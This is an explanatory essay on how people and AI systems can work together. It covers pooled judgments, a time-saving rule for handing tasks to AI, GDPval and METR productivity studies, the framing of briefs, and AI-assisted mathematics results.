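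MIT's press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), is about the November paper. It names Kong as lead author, discusses trust and mentions the coming presentation at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. But its claim that teams with high overlap and strong correlation neglect perform "worse than either would on their own" fits only the February model.

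### Pooling the answers

So far the person has combined the AI's judgment with her own in her head. The alternative is to collect the two judgments separately and combine them using a fixed rule.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting one of two outcomes. Each judge, human or machine, gives an answer and a degree of confidence. The method estimates a weight for each judge from past cases, multiplies it by the judge's confidence, and adds up the weighted votes for each answer.

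The researchers tested it on BrainBench, where the task is to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a copy with altered results. The 171 human experts each judged three of 100 cases. The AI judges were three Llama 2 models. Each model's confidence was the difference between how improbable it rated the two versions. The models outperformed the experts, yet adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped. An expert who is wrong more often than the models is still useful if she is confident mainly when she is right.

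In a second test, 145 people and five image classifiers identified objects in 1,200 distorted pictures. With heavy distortion, most of the classifiers did better than people, and adding a person again improved every team. This time the method worked just as well without the confidence ratings.

Yáñez and colleagues chose fairly weak language models and the set of cases with the smaller gap between people and models, because a person may have nothing to add to a much better model. Their results show that a person who is somewhat less accurate than the model can help, but not that adding experts would still improve accuracy with a 2026 model on the same task.

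Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, applied pooling to medical diagnosis, where a question can have thousands of possible answers. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses by physicians from an online training platform, and asked five language models for their five most likely diagnoses in each case. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on the accuracy of the physician or model that supplied it. If a physician lists pneumonia and then asthma, a model lists bronchitis and then pneumonia, and both have equal weight, pneumonia wins with 1.5 points.

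The five models pooled together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding a single physician still improved the results of each model on its own. Individual models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician had included it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and groups of five physicians had included it in 55% to 65%. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

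Pooling answers is easier in one respect when questions are open-ended. Two judges who both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer. But when physicians and models chose from more than 83,000 disorders and both were wrong, they seldom ranked the same disorder first, so correct answers added up while errors were spread across many disorders. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong.

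The researchers formed these groups only in their calculations, and no physician saw a model's list. The cases were text without images, and the platform's editors had selected them partly for teaching. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

### Advice, discussion or a vote?

A rule can be as simple as a tiebreak. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated one using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. A person and an AI judged each case separately. The rule accepted their answer if they agreed, and otherwise took the answer of a second person who hadn't seen the AI's. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

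The difference arose in the third of cases where the person's own judgment differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker, a second person working independently, reached the same answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people rejected its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the tiebreaker. But the AI was right in most conflicts, so compared with giving advice, the tiebreak gained about eight correct answers per hundred cases and lost about four.

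The tiebreak needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the gain comes from extra labour. It also needs people with some skill at the task. On hotel reviews, where people were right only 51.1% of the time, the tiebreak did worse than advice with explanations.

When a person and a model discuss a question freely, their answers are no longer independent, but they can exchange reasons. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) had 30 medical students discuss exam questions with GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.7% for the partner who was better beforehand, usually the model. In one exchange, the student supplied a prescribing rule for children and the model corrected its answer. In another, the model stated a wrong answer with certainty, and the student gave up the right answer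 and became more confident.

The students chose which questions to discuss, so the gain may not apply to the questions they skipped. Discussion may also be no better than combining the partners' answers without talking. In about a fifth of the discussed questions, the better partner had low confidence and was right only 24.5% of the time, while the other partner was right 67.0% of the time. Switching to the other partner's answer in those cases would have gained up to 8.0 points without any conversation, compared with 5.9 from the discussion.

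The evidence that discussion helps is stronger for groups of people. Sheffer and colleagues randomly assigned other students to discuss questions in groups of three or to answer twice alone. The accuracy of the groups' majority vote rose from 78.6% to 85.5% after discussion, while students who worked alone barely improved. The evidence conflicts for groups of models alone. In the same study, the accuracy of the better of two models fell from 80.3% to 77.7% after discussion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small groups of models discussed estimates in four domains, and pooling their agreed answers was more accurate than pooling a much larger number of independent ones.

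### What pooling requires

The judges must commit to their answers before they learn each other's. Once the doctor has seen the AI's answer, hers partly reflects it, and a rule that treats the two as separate will count that part twice. Judges who answer separately may still have relied on the same evidence, such as the same X-ray, and a rule that simply multiplied their odds would count that evidence twice. Weights learned from past cases can correct for the average overlap, but they can't be used to tell which judge has extra information in a particular case.

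The answers must also be comparable. Zöller and colleagues had to translate free-text diagnoses into a standard medical vocabulary so that two names for the same disease counted as the same answer. Learning the weights requires past cases with known answers, and using confidence as well requires judges who tend to be more confident when they are right.

A whole market report meets none of these requirements, because you can't average two ten-page drafts, but parts of it can meet them. For example, the manager could write down her own estimate of first-year sales in Poland, and how sure she is of it, before asking the AI for one. If the company has made enough such forecasts before, it can work out how much weight to give each estimate. The recommendation to the board depends on reasons as well as a number, so for that part she would gain more by asking the AI for its evidence and checking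 which parts she already knew.

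## How can one decide which tasks to hand over?

Handing a task to AI saves time when the hours a good draft would spare, multiplied by the chance of getting one, exceed the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work. Applying this rule takes four quantities:

- H is the time the task takes by hand. (In the comparison of teams, H stood for a score. From here on it is a number of hours.)
- M is the time it takes to instruct the AI and get a draft.
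- R is the time it takes to review the draft.
- w is the chance that the draft is acceptable.

One can measure the first three with a clock. People often misjudge w, and the rule also needs a correction for bad drafts that the reviewer misses.

### One try

Suppose the manager with the market report asks the AI for one draft, reviews it, and writes the report herself if the draft isn't good enough. She spends M + R whatever happens, and with probability 1 − w she spends H as well. On average the job takes

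M + R + (1 − w) × H.

This is less than H when

w > (M + R) / H.

If the job takes 7 hours by hand, and instructing and reviewing take 1 hour together, one try saves time on average when w, the chance of a good draft, is above 1/7, or about 14%. This is because a good draft saves six hours and a bad one wastes one. At a w of 0.7, the job takes 3.1 hours on average, a saving of 3.9. But she would finish in 1 hour seven times out of ten and need 8 hours the other three times, which matters if the report is due that evening.

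The threshold is much higher for short tasks. *Management as AI superpower*, an essay by the business professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, gives the example of a one-hour task whose result takes half an hour to check. For this task, w must exceed 50% even if writing the instructions takes no time. The essay also considers a seven-hour task with an hour of checking and a w of 72%, and puts the saving at 3 hours. The formula gives 4 hours if only checking is counted, and 3 if writing the prompt takes another hour. Mollick argues that people who know the subject gain the most, because they give clearer instructions and notice problems sooner, which raises w and lowers R.

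### Several tries

If the first draft is bad, the manager can ask for another. When she allows up to n tries before writing the report herself, the average time is

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H.

The first part is the time she spends on drafts, and the second is the time she spends writing by hand if all of them fail. With H at 7 hours and M + R at 1 hour, the formula gives these averages:

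| Chance of an acceptable draft | One try | Two tries | Three tries | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.3 hours | 7.6 hours | 7.8 hours | 10.0 hours |
| 0.3 | 5.9 hours | 5.1 hours | 4.6 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 0.7 | 3.1 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.4 hours |

Allowing more tries doesn't lower the 14% threshold. After a failed draft, the manager must again decide whether to spend one hour for the same chance of avoiding seven. If the first try was worth making, so is the second; otherwise, further tries add to the loss.

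This holds only if every draft has the same chance of success. But a failed draft is often a sign that the task is hard for the model. Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time on half of her tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and she can't tell the two kinds apart. Her first draft has a 50% chance of success. The chance drops to 18% after one failure and to 11% after two, which is below the threshold, so she should stop then. However, a failed draft may also show her what was missing from her instructions, which would raise w for the next one.

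### When a bad draft gets through

So far the manager has noticed every bad draft. Let c be the share of bad drafts that her review catches, and L the cost, in hours, of one that she misses. One try then costs, on average,

M + R + (1 − w) × c × H + (1 − w) × (1 − c) × L.

If w is 0.7 and c is 0.8, then out of 100 drafts 30 are bad, and she catches 24 and misses 6. The average saving is 4.32 − 0.06 × L hours, which falls to zero when L reaches 72 hours, or about $3,900 at a wage of $54 an hour. A wrong figure in an internal memo will usually cost less than this, but a wrong estimate of the Polish market that leads the company to open there could cost far more.

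The next table gives the lowest w at which one try is worthwhile, again with H at 7 hours and M + R at 1 hour.

| Cost of a missed bad draft | Review catches 95% | Review catches 80% | Review catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 20 hours | 22% | 38% | 56% |
| 72 hours | 41% | 70% | 85% |
| 200 hours | 64% | 87% | 94% |
| 1,000 hours | 89% | 97% | 99% |

If a missed error wastes no more time than doing the job by hand would take, the quality of the review doesn't affect the threshold. If it wastes 200 hours, a careful reviewer can work with a mediocre model, but a careless one needs a model that almost never fails. The manager may also overestimate c, the chance that the reviewer catches an error, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

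### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that work done by hand has no mistakes, which understates the case for using the AI. Suppose 5% of the reports that the manager writes herself contain an equally serious mistake that nobody catches. The gain then vanishes at an L of about 196 hours instead of 72. If the share is above about 8%, handing the job over is worthwhile however serious a mistake is, because she would let more errors through on her own than with the AI.

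Several other assumptions are also too simple:

- The reviewer never rejects a good draft. If she does, she wastes the time she spends redoing it.
- A bad draft is worthless. In practice she may keep the good half and rewrite the rest, which makes failure cheaper.
- All the hours belong to one person. If the manager's assistant produces drafts with AI and the manager has to review them, the assistant may save time while the two together lose it.
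- Only time and errors matter. The rule gives no value to what the manager learns by writing the report, or to how well she can defend it before the board.

### What GDPval measured

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has estimated most of these quantities for office work with a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by an expert. The full set contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the products include spreadsheets, slide decks and design files.

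For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the human's product with the AI's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because some models have recognisable habits; Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time, so w depends partly on who is judging. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

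The paper's appendix uses the formulas above to estimate the time an expert saves by trying the model once or repeatedly, then doing the task by hand if no draft is satisfactory. On average, the task took 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft in less than five minutes. With these averages, the threshold for w is about 28%, twice the figure in the manager's example, because reviewing took longer relative to doing the task by hand.

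| Model | Win rate | Speed of drafting alone | Speed with one try | Speed with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times human speed | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-4o was below the threshold, so using it would have slowed the experts down, and trying again would have slowed them further. GPT-5 drafted 90 times as fast as a person, but the whole job went only 12% faster with one try.

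These are calculations, and no expert worked through the tasks this way. They leave out the time needed to write the prompts, which already existed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculations also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and the possibility that the expert's own work is poor.

The results depend heavily on what counts as acceptable. In this analysis, a draft succeeds only if it beats an experienced professional's work, which is a higher standard than many jobs need. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. If a draft only has to be usable, GPT-5's w rises from 39% to roughly 82%, and one try cuts the average time by more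 than half instead of about a tenth. About 2% of all its drafts would still be catastrophic, so c still matters.

### How the scores have moved

Newer models are far above the threshold. GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 72% of GDPval comparisons, according to One Useful Thing. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The series may not continue, since EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra.

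With a w of 84.9% and the drafting and review times from 2025, an expert would work about 2.3 times as fast as by hand. Even if the model never failed (w = 1), the expert would work only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing each draft would still take 109 minutes. As w approaches 1, most further time savings would have to come from reducing the review time, R.

Software firms have already run into this limit. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. R can therefore grow when people hand over more work, with much of the increase falling on reviewers,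 so a firm cannot measure it once and treat it as constant.

An office also can't work out its own w from GDPval scores. The tasks come fully specified, whereas in most jobs somebody first has to work out what is wanted (GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut context from the prompts). GDPval also excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. Models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. Long tasks have a lower threshold, because H is large, but they also have a lower w, so the rule doesn't generally favour long or short tasks.

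Other tests give very different results for the same model. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project, such as an architectural design or an animation, at least as well as a paid professional. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 succeeds on 6.3% of projects, compared with 84.9% on GDPval. Fable 5, the best model in those results, reaches 15.8%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two leading models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

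### The jagged frontier

A task that is easy for a person may be hard for an AI, and two tasks that look equally difficult may have very different values of w. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) called the boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged technological frontier". They studied 758 management consultants and gave GPT-4 to only some of them. On 18 tasks that the researchers judged within the model's abilities, such as developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher.

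The researchers chose one further task to be just beyond the frontier. In this business case, the consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the obvious reading of the figures was misleading. AI lowered the share of correct answers on it by 19 percentage points, the result that *Harnessing Abundance* revisits.

The unevenness persists in models newer than GPT-4, as the gap between GPT-5.5's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index shows. So a manager who has seen a model do well on market sizes can't assume it will do well on import rules, even if she finds the rules easier.

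### Developers who thought they were faster

The consultants were working on unfamiliar cases, and people might judge AI better on work they know well. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The tasks were mostly bug fixes and new features, and took two hours on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without permission to use AI. Most of those who used it worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

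| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. But they were wrong about how AI would affect their speed, and weeks of experience didn't correct the mistake. When AI was allowed, they were free to ignore it, so access to it should not have slowed them down if they had known which tasks it would help with and had cared only about speed.

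Becker and colleagues used screen recordings and interviews to look for causes of the slowdown, though they warn that this part of the analysis is speculative. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. This fits the rule, because their expertise had already made H small, while large projects full of unwritten conventions kept w low.

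The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Some developers said AI made the work less tiring, so they may have knowingly given up some speed for ease. The researchers expected AI to do better in new or unfamiliar projects and thought better models might soon speed up even developers like these.

### Why the newer figures are unreliable

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explained why they no longer trusted this kind of experiment. AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more. METR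 (2026) gives several reasons to think that the data miss some of the largest gains:

- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
- Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI.
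- Participants who ran agents often did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and by more than its estimates suggest, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much. Any firm that applies the rule has the same problem, because it no longer knows H once nobody is willing to do the task by hand.

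The developers may by now have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Like the original data, this estimate leaves out the tasks that developers held back.

Asking people directly produces much larger estimates. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that it makes quicker but that matter less. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon, when she would never have spent a week building it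 herself, and count the whole week as time saved. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic than the others, or they may have relied too much on the old result.

A more recent design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The experiment therefore measures the gain from one model over another, but not how much time either saves compared with working by hand.

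### Estimating w from a sample

Since impressions are unreliable, the manager would do better to test the AI on past work. She could decide what she would accept, then have the AI draft one section from each of ten old reports and record how many drafts pass and how long she spends on each. If seven pass, her best estimate of w is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%.

The more time a missed error would lose her, the more evidence she needs before handing over the task, so ten drafts may be enough for some tasks and not for others. If a missed error would lose about as much time as doing the job by hand takes, the threshold is 14%, and even the bottom of the interval is well above it. If it would lose 72 hours and she catches 80% of bad drafts, the threshold is 70%. Even ten passes out of ten would then fall just short, because the interval would start at 69%. She would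 also need to estimate c, the share of bad drafts she catches, for example by having a colleague hide known errors in some of the drafts.

### Splits that researchers have tested

The rule treats a task as one block, but a team can also divide the task and test the division as a whole. One of the largest such tests was in breast cancer screening in Sweden, using an image classifier rather than generative AI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, the AI sorted the examinations by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists decided in every case whether to call the woman back.

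Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%.

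This split uses the AI's risk score to separate mammograms for which one reader is probably enough from those that should get two, so it doesn't need a single w for all of them. The trial could also measure missed errors, because a cancer that screening overlooks often causes symptoms before the next appointment. To sort its reports the same way, a company would need a score that reliably identifies the risky ones and a way to find out later which of the others were wrong.

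In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divided auditing work between people and generative AI. The auditors try to make a shopping chatbot fail, for example by getting it to recommend a herbal supplement in place of medication. The researchers drew on earlier studies and 15 meetings with three industry practitioners to assign each activity one of three levels of AI involvement. At the "augmented" level, the AI proposes something and a person decides.

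| Activity | Level | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Augmented | The AI suggests messages to try, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspecting | Reserved | The auditor reads the chatbot's reply and decides what to do next |
| Judging | Augmented | The AI flags possible failures, and the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Reporting | Augmented | The AI drafts a report, and the auditor edits and submits it |
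| Combining | Automated | The AI groups the findings of many audits |
| Reviewing | Reserved | The company's staff decide which findings matter |

In the test, 71 students each spent 12 minutes auditing with the AI's help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order. With the AI's help, an average of 14.2% of their attempts made the chatbot fail, compared with 4.0% without it. They also tried 3.3 different approaches on average instead of 2.5. About half of them found no failures either way.

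The increase is hard to interpret because the students decided what counted as a failure, and with AI they made that decision after seeing the AI's verdict. The AI flagged 89% of all attempts, and some students complained that it flagged harmless replies. When it flagged something, the students' choice of failure category matched the AI's 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The extra failures may therefore include harmless replies that the students would have passed over without the AI, as well as real discoveries. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI.

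The auditor formally had the final say over exploring, judging and reporting, but the AI's help affected these tasks differently. When the AI suggested messages, 21 students used none of its suggestions, 33 used only its suggestions, and 17 mixed them with their own messages. Some said the suggestions gave them ideas, and a few said they began to imitate them. When the AI supplied a finished verdict or report, the students had less to do, and most simply accepted it.

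The experiment compares the whole arrangement with no AI, so it can't show that this split is better than another. A further experiment could test this by giving every student the suggested messages but letting only half of them see the AI's verdict before recording their own.

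## What does a person add by framing the problem?

A brief helps only where the AI would otherwise have assumed something wrong. If the manager asks for her market report in English and the AI would have done so anyway, the instruction adds nothing. If she forgets to mention that her company sells only through its own shops, the AI may assume it sells online, and most of the report will be about the wrong business. The value of her framing is the score of the report the AI writes from her brief, minus the score of the one it would have written from a bare request.

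### Three acts of framing

Framing involves choosing the question, supplying context that the AI lacks, and defining what counts as success. The manager could do each of these badly or well:

| Act | Poor brief | Good brief |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | "Write ten pages on electric bicycles in Poland." | "Should we start selling to commuters in Poland next year, yes or no?" |
| Supplying context | Nothing | "We sell only through our own shops, our cheapest model costs €2,400, and we can build at most 3,000 more bicycles a year." |
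| Defining success | "Make it thorough and professional." | "The board will agree only if we break even within three years. Give a source for every figure, and say which figure would change the answer if it were wrong." |

Given the poor question, the AI may write ten accurate pages about renting bicycles to tourists, and checking the figures would not reveal the problem. Without the context, it may answer the right question for a different company, such as one that sells cheap bicycles by post. If the manager doesn't define success, the AI can't identify a report without a break-even date as unfinished. She also can't estimate w, the chance of an acceptable draft, until she decides what she would accept.

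### What happens when the brief gets shorter

Tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, normally come with full instructions. To test how much these matter, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts judged GPT-5's work worse with the short prompts, and the researchers report that the model struggled to work out the context.

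The cuts removed part of the standard for success along with the context, so the experiment can't separate their effects. GPT-5 also couldn't ask for the missing information, whereas a colleague given the same short brief probably would have asked.

Another test in the same paper comes closer to isolating what the standard of success adds. The researchers told GPT-5 to convert its finished files into images, look for faults such as cut-off text, and fix them before submitting. It then inspected its pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had spoiled over half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its win rate against professionals rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 could evidently already produce cleaner files, but it usually didn't check for these faults until told to. The researchers wrote this instruction once and used it for every task, so a company could do the same with its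 own house rules.

### The same facts, one at a time

People often supply context in pieces, as they notice what the AI has misunderstood. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested whether a model does as well this way as when it gets everything at once. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, such as writing short programs, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents.

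In one of the arithmetic problems, a boy called Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user wants to know how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals one fact per message. A model that responds as soon as it has the hourly rate and the target will answer three hours. It has to change that to five hours when the user mentions the melting, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

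The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using another language model to play the user. Scores were 39% lower on average when the facts arrived one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 97.4% to 68.1% on programming and from 90.2% to 64.3% on arithmetic. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason step by step before answering, lost about as much as the others.

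Further conditions help to explain the loss. These are the scores of GPT-4o, averaged over four of the tasks:

| How GPT-4o received the information | Score |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them restated at the end | 76.6 |

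Splitting and rewording the instruction did little harm in itself, since GPT-4o scored almost as well with all the pieces in one message. In the last row, GPT-4o had a complete list of the facts in a single message by the end of the conversation, yet it scored 14 points lower than when it saw the same list in a fresh conversation. The earlier exchange must have lowered its score. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong attempts. A manager who has spent an hour discovering what she should have told the AI would therefore do better to put it all into one message in a new conversation.

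Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's best runs were only moderately worse when the facts came in pieces, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Someone who gets a good answer from one such conversation could easily get a bad one the next time.

The simulated users always stayed on topic and eventually revealed everything, so the researchers expect real conversations to go worse. But the newest models they tested date from early 2025, and developers may since have trained models to wait or ask before answering.

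### Where medical information got lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied real people describing medical problems to an AI. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to work through scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or with whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

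When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

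The transcripts show how far the right condition got in each group:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model names one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

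On average, the drop was about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and at least another 34 from the second to the third.

The first loss comes largely from poor framing. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Several people also asked a poor question. Someone who asks whether stress could be the cause invites an answer about stress, when they need to know what the cause might be. The models also contributed to this loss. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

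The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Describing the symptoms better would not have solved this. If the models had named a relevant condition in 94.9% of conversations and people had still kept only half of them, about 48% of final answers would have included one, which is higher than the actual 34.5% but still far below the models' own score.

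The models' score of 94.9% also depended on human framing. They received a clear description written by doctors and the exact questions the researchers wanted answered. A real patient has no such text and has to decide which of a dozen sensations to mention. The participants also had the text, so in this respect their task was easier than a patient's, although they had less at stake.

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and newer models have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that will help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do and what people get from it. Simulated users are a poor way to find out. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A model also played the user in the snowball experiment,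 which is a reason to treat the size of the loss found there as a rough guide.

### Can AI choose and steer the questions?

Patients and managers know things that an AI doesn't, but in scientific research most of the context is already public. Research is therefore a good place to test whether people are still needed to choose questions and decide how to pursue them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) was written after a month in which AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It says that human researchers "still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies" and interpret the results.

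This is already out of date as a general claim about strategies. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Computer scientists widely believed that any method for solving it must take exponentially longer as the number of variables grows. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) disproved this with a faster method. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and people then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

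Google has reported work both with and without a human guide. In December 2026, its Cogentic system, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. In some number systems, a number can be factored into primes in more than one way, and the conjecture predicts how often and how badly this happens. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the system produced the initial discovery and the later advances under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The article doesn't describe his guidance, which could have ranged from suggesting methods to pointing out dead ends.

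A week earlier, Google had released six papers on subjects including factoring large numbers and approximating equilibria in games. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports that Cogentic wrote all six from the original problem statements without a mathematician's help. The same system can therefore produce new results with or without a mathematician guiding it. Nobody has published a comparison of guided and unguided work on the same problem, so how much Pagano added is unknown.

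The claim about the agenda holds up better. Mathematicians and computer scientists had posed the main questions in these cases long before, some of them decades ago. A famous open problem comes with all three acts of framing already done: someone has stated the question, the published literature provides the context, and a proof succeeds if every step follows, which a computer can check. The AI therefore needed little from its users, but few questions in office work come already framed like this.

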